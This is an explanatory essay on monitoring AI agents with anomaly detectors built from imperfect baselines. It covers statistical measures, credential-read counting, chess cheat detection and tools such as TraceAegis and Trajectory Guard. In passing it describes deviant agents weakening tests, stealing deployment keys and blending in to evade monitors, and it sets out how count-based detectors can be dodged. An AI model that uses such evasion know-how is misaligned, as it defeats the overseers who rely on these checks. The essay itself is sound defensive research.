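# Catching deviant AI agent behavior with imperfect predictive models of the agent

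## Watching an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

An AI agent pursues a task through a series of actions, such as searching files or running commands, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies let such agents work unattended on code, email and customer records, so someone has to notice when a run goes wrong. One way is to fit a model of normal behavior to records of ordinary runs and look closely at whatever departs from it. Security engineers have long used this method, called anomaly detection, to monitor computer users and programs. With AI agents, the model is usually poor and cannot predict what the agent will do next. It is an open question how much deviant behavior such a model can still catch, and how many false alarms it will raise.

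Suppose a coding agent fixes bugs in a company's software. It has about twenty tools, including ones to search text, open and edit files, run tests, install packages and send web requests. Given a bug report, the agent might search for a function's name, read two files, change four lines, run the tests and stop. The run's trajectory is the full record of the task, the actions, the resulting observations, and the agent's written reasoning if anyone keeps it. The overseer has several thousand trajectories from past months, nearly all of them uneventful.

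*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) writes the agent's behavior as aₜ = π(hₜ, G, T). The action at step t depends on the history h of earlier actions and observations, the goal G and the set of tools T. The rule π is the agent's policy. In an agent built on a language model, the policy usually gives each possible action a probability, and the software samples one. The overseer works with a baseline rather than π. The baseline is a model of normal behavior that comes from past runs or from some trusted source. An overseer who had the agent's weights would still need a baseline, because the weights show what this agent tends to do, which is little help when the agent itself may be deviant.

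### From break-ins to agents

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who published "An Intrusion-Detection Model" in 1987. Denning reasoned that an intruder will use a computer differently from the account's owner. Her model therefore keeps a statistical profile of each user, based on data such as login times, commands and file access. It compares every new entry in the system's log with the matching profile, updates the profile where necessary, and reports an anomaly when the entry does not fit. The model does not depend on the type of computer or attack, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before.

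Researchers later moved from users to programs, profiling the short sequences of requests that a program makes to the operating system. In 2022, others built a benchmark for telling suspect policies from a trusted one. Liu and colleagues apply the security approach to language-model agents by treating the sequence of tool calls as the log. *TrajAD* (2026) defines anomaly detection on agent trajectories as a separate task. The approach is harder to apply to agents because a mail server does much the same job every day, while an agent gets a new task in plain language each time and its normal behavior changes with the task. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first tried the old idea almost unchanged, averaging the steps of a trajectory into one list of numbers and looking for outliers. This failed because the averaging diluted the one bad step among the good ones.

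### Why the next action is hard to foresee

An agent's actions are hard to predict partly because of chance. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories from coding agents on 500 real bug reports, with ten runs of every setup. Runs of the same agent on the same bug typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, the median first difference was at the fifth token, or at the 56th when the temperature was zero. Runs can differ even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests slightly change the calculation.

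A small difference between two runs can grow into a different outcome. In one pair of runs on the web framework Django, the agent's reasoning matched for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

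How much an agent's actions vary between runs depends on the task and the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions, with only three tools available, and found an average of between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per question. In a smaller test at temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used only one action sequence per question. Coding tasks allow far more variation. With twenty tools and thirty steps, there are about 10³⁹ possible tool sequences, even before counting the different inputs the agent could give each tool. Nearly every run is therefore unlike any past run, so an overseer learns nothing from the fact that a particular run is new.

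Some parts of an agent's behavior are more predictable than others, though. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 short office tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments (the search terms, dates and message texts passed to the tools). For vaguely worded tasks, agreement on arguments fell to 0.52. This is a problem for an overseer because whether a delete command removes a temporary folder or the customer database depends on the arguments. Varied arguments did not predict failure in the study, but no agent in it had reason to do harm.

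Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. In Liu and colleagues' example of a medical triage agent, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs two departments, and the agent may consult them in either order. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) examined 143,209 coding runs and compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed measurably on at least two of six workflow features, such as the number of actions or the share spent exploring. Two halves of a single agent's runs differed by that standard in 6.4% of comparisons. A record of one competent agent is therefore a doubtful baseline for another.

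The last obstacle is that the agent may be more skilled than its overseer. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. An overseer who is worse than the agent at a task therefore cannot predict all its actions, unless the task is so simple that everyone knows the best move. The outcome can still be predictable. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport cannot guess the turn at any given intersection but is confident of arriving. Coding agents' results can also be somewhat consistent. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep changing a web application, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of only 0.004 across three runs.

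The comfort is limited because the passenger knows where the driver is going, while an overseer who suspects deviance is unsure of the agent's goal. A surprising action does not by itself resolve that uncertainty. When a strong chess player makes an unexpected move, the player most likely saw something good, but the same move from someone moving pieces at random is probably a blunder.

### Coarse, miscalibrated and outdated baselines

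A coarse baseline only summarizes an agent's behavior. For example, a baseline for Claude Opus 4.6 could use Badertdinov and Golubev's figures: about 47 actions per task, of which 32% read files, 13% change them and 4% inspect pending changes. Nobody could predict the agent's next command from these figures, but such summaries can help identify the agent. Using eight of them, the two researchers correctly identified which of 111 agent setups had produced a batch of runs 85% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance, though differences in the mix of tasks may have helped.

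A miscalibrated baseline gives probabilities that do not match how often things happen, such as 1% for installing a package when the agent does so in 10% of its steps. Miscalibration is separate from coarseness. Forecasts that give each of the twenty tools a 5% chance at every step are perfectly calibrated overall, since one in twenty comes true, but they contain no information about the agent's behavior. Mehta found that the share of runs that agree on an answer, when used as the probability that the answer is right, is off by 9 to 17 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

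A baseline that was once accurate can become outdated. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.6 used a flag that shortens the output in 22.7% of its tests, while Opus 5 used it in 99.8%. Behavior also varies with the harness. Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool under one harness and 92% under another. None of these changes is misbehavior, but they all depart from the old baseline. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds causes of such departures from outside the agent, including new kinds of users, changed document collections and hostile use.

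A coarse baseline needs more detail, a miscalibrated one needs its probabilities checked against fresh normal runs, and an outdated one needs new data. A real baseline may well need all three fixes.

### Unusual and harmful are different things

An anomaly is behavior that is improbable under the baseline. Deviant behavior is behavior that breaks what the overseer intended or permitted. For the coding agent the two combine like this:

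| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Reads the failing file, edits it, runs the tests | Weakens a test until the bug no longer shows, as it did in many recorded runs |
| **Unusual** | Finds a slow loop with a profiling tool that no earlier run used | Sends the company's deployment key to an outside address |

An overseer wants to separate harmful behavior from harmless behavior, but a baseline can only separate unusual behavior from usual behavior. Liu and colleagues class a tool sequence as abnormal if it departs from previously observed orderings or if its steps do not make sense together. A triage agent that consults a department before looking up the symptoms is abnormal in this sense, though the patient may come to no harm. The cause may also lie outside the agent, such as a tool that returns a nonsensical answer by mistake or one whose output hides an attacker's instructions.

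Anomaly detection is useful only to the extent that unusual behavior is also deviant. The available evidence covers only proxies, with failed tasks standing in for deviance and inconsistency between repeated runs standing in for unusualness. These proxies are partly related. Yagubyan's agents succeeded 90% of the time where their tool order was steady and 61% where it was not. Mehta found a similar gap, but much of it came from the difficulty of the questions, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the link disappeared once Mehta controlled for difficulty. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats consistency as independent of correctness, since an agent can fail the same way every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than the more erratic Llama 3.1 70B, but a larger share of them looked like normal behavior. Of its errors, 61% fell on questions where it took at most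 two routes in ten runs, against 25% for Llama.

### The measures

Surprisal measures how improbable an action was. If the baseline gave the action probability q, its surprisal is −log₂ q, in bits. An action with a probability of one in four has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal of actions drawn from the distribution p, or H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where the sum runs over all possible actions a. An agent that picks evenly among twenty tools has an entropy of 4.3 bits per action, and one that picks evenly between two has 1 bit. Normal behavior has this much surprisal on average even under a perfect baseline.

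KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a)/q(a)). It is the average extra surprisal from using q as the baseline when the actions follow p. For the test flag, with Opus 5's habit as p and Opus 4.6's as q, the divergence is 2.1 bits per test run, all of it due to the outdated baseline. Swapping p and q gives 6.2 bits, so the order matters.

The remaining measures describe the detector. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 runs are deviant, and a detector flags 9 of them and 100 of the 9,990 normal runs. Its detection rate, the share of deviant runs that it flags, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal runs that it flags, is about 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are deviant, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

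All of these measures change with the score at which the alarm goes off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance without fixing that score. It is the probability that a random deviant run scores higher than a random normal one, and scoring runs by chance gives 50%. If two deviant runs score 9 and 4 and three normal runs score 1, 3 and 5, the deviant run scores higher in five of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 83%.

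AUROC does not depend on how rare deviance is, so it can be high while precision is low. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a 2026 medical paper, explains this problem for rare complications. Mehta tried to spot wrong answers from disagreement between runs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the AUROC was 78%, and 72% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with about 28% of all its answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AUROC was 62%, and 24% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with about 18% of all its answers. None of these figures depends on the baseline naming the next action correctly, and a short proof shows that a weak predictor can still detect deviance well.

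## Why a poor predictor can still be a good detector

An overseer can easily tell a deviant agent from a normal one even when it can't predict either agent's next action well. Suppose a normal agent picks uniformly at random among its twenty tools at every step, while a deviant agent picks uniformly at random among only ten of them. No predictor can guess the normal agent's next tool correctly more than 5% of the time, or the deviant agent's more than 10%. But the deviant agent never uses the other ten tools, while the normal agent has a one in two chance of avoiding them at each step, so it avoids them for ten steps in a row in only one run out of 1,024. If the overseer raises an alarm whenever none of those ten tools appears in the first ten actions, it catches every deviant run and flags about 0.1% of the normal ones.

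A model predicts well only if it gives the right action a high probability, but it can detect deviance by measuring something that normal and deviant agents do at different rates. The overseer still has to pick the right thing to measure, which in this example means knowing which ten tools to watch.

### Counting credential reads

Suppose the coding agent's baseline records only that 0.5% of actions in normal runs read a credential file, which holds passwords or access keys. A deviant agent looking for a way into other systems reads such files in 3% of its actions. Over 500 actions, the overseer should expect 2.5 reads from a normal agent and 15 from the deviant one. If the actions are independent, an alarm at eight or more reads catches about 98% of deviant runs and flags about 0.4% of normal ones.

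This baseline is useless for predicting the next tool. It predicts only whether the next action will read a credential file, and its best guess is always no. The overseer can set the alarm without a model of the deviant agent, since the limit of eight reads follows from the 0.5% figure and the number of false alarms the overseer will accept. The overseer needs the 3% figure only to estimate how many deviant runs the alarm would catch.

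The length of the run matters a great deal. In the table, each alarm keeps false alarms at or below about 0.5%:

| Actions | Expected reads, normal | Expected reads, deviant | Alarm at | Normal runs flagged | Deviant runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 reads | 0.4% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 reads | 0.2% | 35% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 15 | 8 reads | 0.4% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 30 | 12 reads | 0.5% | over 99.99% |

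These figures depend on the 0.5% rate being correct. If normal agents read credential files in 1% of their actions instead, the alarm at eight reads would flag about 13% of normal 500-action runs. A detector can therefore work well with a coarse baseline, but it can fail if the baseline's rates are wrong.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Suppose nine in ten normal runs read no credential files, while the tenth deploys software and reads 25. The average is still 0.5%, but the alarm now flags 10% of normal runs. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a set of lecture slides, describes the same problem in flood insurance. An insurer may expect 10 of 100 houses to flood. If the houses stand close together, the expected number stays the same but the range of likely results gets wider. An overseer should therefore set the alarm using both the average and the spread of counts across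 real normal runs.

### How the evidence adds up

KL divergence puts a number on the difference between the two agents. With natural logarithms it comes out in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. For the deviant agent measured against the normal one it is

0.03 ln(0.03/0.005) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.995) ≈ 0.029 nats per action.

A single action is thus almost no evidence, but the evidence from many actions adds up. The standard way to combine it is the likelihood-ratio test. *Quantum Relative Entropy* (Blue, 2024) uses this test to prove the result below. For each action, the overseer divides its probability under the deviant hypothesis by its probability under the normal one, takes the logarithm, and adds the result to a running total. Here every credential read adds ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, and every other action subtracts about 0.025. After 500 actions the total averages +14.5 for the deviant agent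 and −8.2 for the normal one. For a given number of actions, the total depends only on the number of reads, so the test amounts to counting them.

The Chernoff-Stein lemma describes how quickly the miss rate can fall as observations accumulate. Let P be the distribution of normal behavior and Q that of deviant behavior, and let βₙ be the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve with n independent observations when the false-alarm rate is held at a fixed level between 0 and 1. As n grows, −(1/n) ln βₙ approaches the divergence D(P‖Q) (MIT lecture notes, 2024). The lowest achievable miss rate therefore falls roughly as e^(−nD(P‖Q)).

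If the overseer fixes the false alarm rate and wants to reduce misses, the relevant divergence is that of normal from deviant behavior, which is 0.016 nats per action in the example. The figure of 0.029 nats applies when the overseer fixes the detection rate and wants to reduce false alarms. Overseers will usually prefer to fix the false alarm rate because a miss tends to be much worse than a false alarm, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* notes.

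The lemma describes very long runs, and detection misses more deviant behavior in shorter ones. At 500 actions, e^(−nD) is about 0.03%, but the eight-read alarm misses 1.7% of deviant runs. Doubling the run to 1,000 actions cuts the misses to about 0.005%. The lemma also assumes one decision after a set number of actions. An overseer who checks after every action has more chances of a false alarm, and so needs a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated checks.

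### What a summary can lose

A count of credential reads leaves out nearly everything in a trajectory. By the data-processing inequality, if f is any way of summarizing the record, then D(f(P)‖f(Q)) ≤ D(P‖Q), so summarizing can reduce the divergence but never increase it. As lecture notes from the Institute for Advanced Study point out, anyone with the full record can compute the summary and then run whatever test works on it. The full record must therefore be at least as good for telling the agents apart.

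Suppose that 90% of a normal agent's credential reads are for the project it is working on, compared with 10% of the deviant agent's. Recording which project's credentials the agent read raises the divergence from 0.029 to about 0.082 nats per action. If both agents take 500 actions per run, recording only the length of the run lowers the divergence to zero, and no number of runs will distinguish them. The inequality assumes that the overseer knows the true distributions. In practice, a more detailed baseline requires estimating more numbers from the same past runs, so it can perform worse than a simple one.

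A coarse baseline can catch a deviation only if the deviation changes the summary and the agent takes enough actions before the harm. If the deviant agent sends a stolen key away at its twentieth action, the alarm, set at two reads, will have caught it only 12% of the time. Lowering the threshold to one read would raise this to 46% but also flag almost 10% of normal runs.

### Catching cheats in chess

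The International Chess Federation (FIDE) already uses a detector of this kind to look for players who secretly consult chess engines, programs that analyze positions and choose moves. Engines play far better than any human, so a player who consults one will tend to play its moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong chess player, built the statistical system FIDE uses.

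Regan's model starts with an engine's valuation of every legal move in a position. It describes the player with three numbers, which Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, calls sensitivity, consistency and heave. They roughly represent strategic judgment, the ability to survive tactical complications, and depth of thinking. Regan fitted them to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of similar Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. The model uses the three numbers and the engine's valuations to give each legal move a probability. It contains no other information about chess.

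The model then compares a player's moves with these probabilities. Let rᵢ be the probability that the player chooses the engine's favorite move in position i. The expected number of matches is Σrᵢ, with a variance of Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ) if the moves are independent. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the resulting z-score as

z = (actual matches − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)).

It measures how many standard deviations the player is above expectation. Regan then corrects for the dependence between decisions in a game, and the full system combines three such tests.

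A chess player rated near 2100 chooses the favorite move of Stockfish, a leading engine, about 50% of the time, according to *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025). The expected share runs from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, a world-class rating. Someone who always guessed that the 2100 player would make Stockfish's move would therefore be wrong about half the time. The probabilities are much more accurate than such guesses, and the slides of *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* report a relative error of about 4% for most rating levels.

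If matching on each move is like a coin flip, a player who matches on 60 of 100 moves has a z-score of 2, which happens by luck about once in 43 cases. A player who keeps up that 60% for 625 moves has a z-score of 5, which happens by luck about once in 3.5 million. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) require a z-score above 5.00 to presume cheating over the board on statistics alone, and above 4.25 online, where cheating is more common. The player then has to rebut that presumption in disciplinary proceedings. A score of 2.50 or more counts only in support of other evidence, such as a hidden phone.

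The baseline has to allow for the difficulty of the positions. In 2022, there was a dispute over whether the grandmaster Hans Niemann had cheated against Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. Regan told The Spectrum, a student newspaper in Buffalo, that Niemann had matched the engine on 71% of moves in one game, about ten percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually would. But many of the best moves were obvious, and the model projected 69% for those positions, so Niemann was only about one standard deviation above expectation. For a coding agent, the equivalent is comparing a deployment run with other deployment runs, which would remove most of the false alarms caused by the clustered credential reads.

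Regan has tested how often the system raises false alarms, using millions of randomized trials on artificial players. His own assessment of its sensitivity was "Can improve?", and it is less clear how many cheats the system catches because few real cases have an undisputed answer.

Cheats can defeat the z-score test by breaking either of the two conditions. Turk and Polson prove that, for a given set of positions, the z-score depends only on the number of matches, not on which positions they occur in. A cheat could therefore consult the engine only in the hardest positions, play a little worse in the easy ones, and leave the total unchanged. Turk and Polson propose a test that also tracks the order of events. In their simulations it caught blatant help 98% of the time within 60 games, but it hardly ever caught subtle help. A cheat may also need help on too few moves for any count of matches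 to reveal it. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, found that one well-chosen engine move per game raised a weak player's average score from about 0.51 to 0.71, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The players were chess programs set to a modest strength.

Chess is also an easier case than agent monitoring. Regan has a huge stock of past games, a rating for each player and fixed rules. Above all, Regan knows what cheating looks like, because engine help pushes a player toward the engine's moves. An overseer who counts credential reads is guessing that misbehavior will involve reading credentials, and will miss an agent that misbehaves in some other way.

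### Predicting the result without the moves

An overseer can sometimes predict the results of an agent's actions instead of the actions themselves, just as a passenger can expect to reach the airport without predicting each turn the driver will take. An overseer may be surer of a capable agent's results than of its actions, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

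Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online encyclopedia entry, makes this precise with a thought experiment. Suppose an observer cannot predict Deep Blue's chess moves and gives each of its 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves on every turn, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

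In this case, detection depends on which summary of behavior the overseer uses. Under the 5% forecasts, every move by either player has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, so no alarm based on those surprisals could distinguish a champion from a player moving at random, however many moves the overseer recorded. The overseer could distinguish them from the results of a few games.

The baseline can describe outcomes rather than actions. According to Arbital, if a short description fits the consequences of an agent's past actions, one can expect similar consequences in the future without predicting the actions. For the coding agent, the description might be that the tests pass, all changed files belong to the project, and no company data has left the network. A detector using this baseline would flag a series of ordinary-looking commands that left a new user account on a server, but not a strange, clever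 way of reaching the expected result.

An outcome baseline has to include side effects, since an agent can fix a bug and steal a key in the same run. It is also less useful against irreversible harm. Once the overseer sees that the key has left the network, it is too late to stop the theft, so it helps to check outcomes that show up early, such as changes in a test copy of the system. Past outcomes also give no warning about an agent that behaves well until it finds something worth stealing.

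### Accurate forecasts that miss the danger

An accurate predictor can also be a poor detector. For example, a forecaster who predicts "no credential read" before every action is right about the deviant agent 97% of the time but never identifies a read.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in real systems. A predictive guardrail model forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposed action so that the agent, or the software around it, can stop before doing harm. The researchers tested seven language models as forecasters on recorded trajectories from two benchmarks, one covering office-style digital work and the other simulated household tasks. Given the history and a proposed action, each model had to judge whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. Counting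 the proposed action as the first, the forecasts extended to the sixth action in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks.

Forecasters with good overall accuracy often had poor recall, which measures the share of risky actions they identified. Most recorded actions were safe, so a model could miss many of the risky ones and still be right most of the time. Several models' recall dropped sharply for actions beyond the first, even though their accuracy held fairly steady. For example, an agent might inspect an internal report, draft a summary and then publish it with people's private details included, and the forecaster would have to flag the third action as risky while the agent is still on the first.

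Zhao and colleagues also tested letting the forecasts block actions. Blocking raised the safety score of all four agents in the digital tasks, but in the household tasks it raised the share of runs with confirmed safe success for only one of four agents. Blocking used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agents without forecasts in the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

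Even the higher safety scores are weak evidence that the forecasts were good. When the researchers reversed the forecasts for one agent, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones risky, its safety score rose from 85 to 90 out of 100, while its task-completion score fell from 82 to 14. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a guardrail can look effective just because it stops the agent from completing tasks.

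These forecasters were language models judging risk, often with the safety rules provided, rather than baselines of normal behavior. The experiment therefore does not test a detector like the credential count, which only has to recognize a pattern in actions that have already happened. It does show that accuracy is a bad way to choose a detector. Some of the less accurate models had steadier recall on longer-range forecasts than the more accurate ones, so an overseer who picked the most accurate model could have missed more of the dangerous actions.

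## Building a baseline from records of normal runs

To build a baseline, the overseer logs the agent's actions, translates each one into a fixed vocabulary and chooses a way to summarize the resulting list. The overseer then computes that summary for past runs presumed normal, and scores each new run by how far its summary differs from theirs. For the coding agent, the log might contain "read src/payments.py", which the overseer translates to "read". The summary might be the share of actions that are reads, and the score the difference between the new run's share and the usual 32%.

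Each step discards information, which limits what the baseline can catch.

### Choosing a log and a vocabulary

The overseer can record tool calls at a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Liu and colleagues do this because an overseer often cannot see the agent's prompts or reasoning. The overseer can also record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded both layers for 4,047 agent sessions, many of them under attack. In one attack, a tampered tool read credentials and copied them into a log file, and neither step appeared in the agent's transcript. Ten detectors averaged an AUROC of 59% on this attack when they used the transcript, prompt and tool descriptions, and 98% when they used system calls. On an attack that planted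 misleading text in retrieved documents, they averaged 91% with the transcript, prompt and tool descriptions, and 70% with system calls. A baseline of normal runs also cannot use events missing from its log, and it might do worse than these detectors, most of which had labelled attacks to learn from.

How a monitor describes each action matters as much as the log of actions itself. *ChainWatch* (2026) proposes a monitor, not yet built at the time, that would reduce every tool call to 20 numbers. Five of them mark the call as reading, writing, executing, using the network or changing a configuration. A monitor using only those five could not distinguish opening a README file from opening a private key.

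Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much leaving out the content of tool calls weakens attack detection. Classifiers trained on labelled attacks reached an AUROC of only about 64% when they used tool names, response lengths and a code number for the arguments. With a numerical representation of the meaning of the arguments and responses, they reached 89% or more. Some of the gain may be spurious, since the attacked sessions all came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so a classifier could have learned to recognize the model.

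The overseer then chooses a summary:

| Baseline | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | How often each kind of action occurs | The order of actions |
| Short sequences | Which actions closely follow which | Links between distant actions |
| Ordering rules | Which tools come before which, and under what conditions | How often the agent uses each tool |
| Learned compression | Whatever helps to reconstruct typical runs | Fine detail, especially in long runs |
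| Goal model | What the agent seems to be pursuing | How it goes about it |
| Peer comparison | What other agents do on the same task | Faults that the peers share |

### Counts and rates

Counts are the crudest summary, but on agents they can work better than more detailed ones. King and colleagues tested five detectors on kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. Four used the full ordered stream of system calls and had AUROCs between 52% and 58%. The fifth used a summary of each session's counts and totals and reached 84%. Only the detector that scored 52% was built purely from normal runs. It was a model that predicts the next system call, a standard tool for monitoring servers, but it did little better than chance on agents.

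The average of a count can still fail to distinguish attacked sessions from normal ones. In the same data, the median normal session and the median attacked session matched on each of the most informative system-call counts. The two groups differed only in roughly the top tenth of sessions, so an overseer would need to record the whole distribution of each count.

A count can also reflect the harness instead of the agent. One of the detectors relied heavily on the number of files in the temporary directory. The harness that produced the detector's training data always wrote files there, but a second harness left none in 57% of sessions, and the detector's AUROC on that second harness was only 66%.

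### Short sequences of calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, kept some of the order. They recorded the system calls of a program during normal use and noted, for each call, which calls came one, two or three places later. Their example of a normal run is

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close.

Suppose a new run has "open" instead of "mmap" in fourth place. Four of its pairs are missing from the table, such as "read" followed by "open" two places later. A run of eight calls contains 18 such pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

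The method worked because programs repeat the same short patterns of system calls. The researchers sent 112 varied test messages through the mail program sendmail, which made more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the table needed only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs, such as those that list or transfer files, mismatched on about 5% to 32% of pairs. Successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates of 0.3% to 4.2%.

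An accidental loop in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other scored 1.8%, well above the weakest attack, so any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged the loop. The study gives no false-alarm rate for new mail, because the researchers kept adding normal messages to the table until nothing mismatched. The table leaves out arguments, and the researchers expected it to miss an intruder using someone else's account.

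Fixed-length sequences are still widely used to detect ransomware and hidden cryptocurrency mining, according to *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework* (2026), though the tables become large and mostly empty. This problem is worse for agents, because a program makes its system calls at fixed places in its code, while an agent chooses each tool call as it runs. With twenty tools, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three calls and 64 million of six. Three thousand runs of 50 actions contain fewer than 150,000 sequences of either length, so the baseline would lack nearly all six-call sequences, including harmless ones.

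### Rules on the order of tool calls

An overseer can work with fewer records by noting only which tools precede others. TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, applies this idea using only the order, inputs and outputs of tool calls. It first sorts the tools into levels. Each tool's level starts as its earliest position in any normal run, and the algorithm then lowers the levels until they are consistent across all runs. For the medical triage agent, looking up symptom keywords is on level 1 and asking which departments are suitable is on level 2. The departments' own tools share level 3 because the agent may consult them in any order.

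The method then splits each run into units with one tool from each level, so a run that consults both orthopedics and psychiatry becomes two units. For every unit, a language model writes a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics". It merges the rules for the same tools, giving "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopedics". When a new run arrives, the software checks whether its units appeared in the normal runs. If they did, a language model checks whether the rules' conditions hold. A run that consults orthopedics before looking up any symptoms fails the first check, and one that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second.

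Liu and colleagues tested the method on the triage agent and on an agent that files purchase requests, generating 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unseen, malicious order of calls, caused by an improper request or a poisoned tool response. The other half had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as psychiatry for back pain. The table gives results with the two language models that did best overall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only if both are.

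| Language model | Agent | Detection rate | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Triage | 97% | 93% | 0.95 | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Purchasing | 93% | 94% | 0.94 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Triage | 96% | 97% | 0.97 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing | 93% | 93% | 0.93 | 7% |

Liu and colleagues did not publish the false-alarm rates, but their other figures imply both these rates and a test set of 300 normal runs per agent. With weaker models, the false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 36%. Precision would be far lower in ordinary use, because abnormal runs are rare there but made up half of the test set.

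The rules help catch deviations that the language model misses on its own. Without them, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of the 150 purchasing runs that had a familiar order but wrong content. With them, it caught 130. Removing the levels lowered F1 on the triage agent from 0.95 to 0.50. In a trial at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 tampered sequences, including one in which a hidden payload made an agent write its report before checking its findings. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm count for the trial.

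Both test agents follow a set workflow. A normal run averages about five calls for the triage agent and nine for the purchasing agent. A coding agent can search, edit and run tests in almost any order, so most of its tools would probably end up on the same level, and the rules would allow nearly everything.

### Compressing whole runs

*Trajectory Guard* learns what normal runs look like without explicit rules. It uses an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to read the steps of a trajectory in order, compress them into 128 numbers and reconstruct the steps from those numbers. After training on normal runs, the network reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. A second part of the network turns the task description into another 128 numbers, and training moves these closer to the numbers for the matching trajectory and further from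 those for other tasks. The detector can therefore flag a sensible plan for the wrong task as well as a garbled plan. With both parts, F1 on the validation set was 0.92, compared with 0.75 for reconstruction alone and 0.82 for task matching alone.

Its developer, Laksh Advani, trained it on 5,752 normal trajectories from two public collections. On held-out data, its F1 was 0.88 for one collection and 0.94 for the other. Judging by the published precision and recall, it flagged about 5% of normal trajectories. It took 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a graphics processor. Advani also tried general language models as judges. The best had an F1 of 0.95, and the commercial ones took 556 to 734 milliseconds per trajectory. The small detector is nearly as accurate as the best judge on this test and at least 17 times as fast as the commercial ones, which matters if a check has to run before every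 action.

The test is fairly easy, however, because the anomalies have nothing to do with the task. Advani made them by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal trajectories. For example, a phone company's agent that should be changing a customer's plan also searches for new apps to download. A deviant agent might instead take only steps that fit the task, or misuse an ordinary tool through the arguments it passes. The test also doesn't cover deliberate attempts to blend in. Inserting steps makes every anomalous trajectory longer than its original, and reconstruction gets worse with length even for normal trajectories, so some of the measured success may come from length alone. Advani also used GPT-5's anomalies to set the alarm threshold, so the detector had some help from labelled faults.

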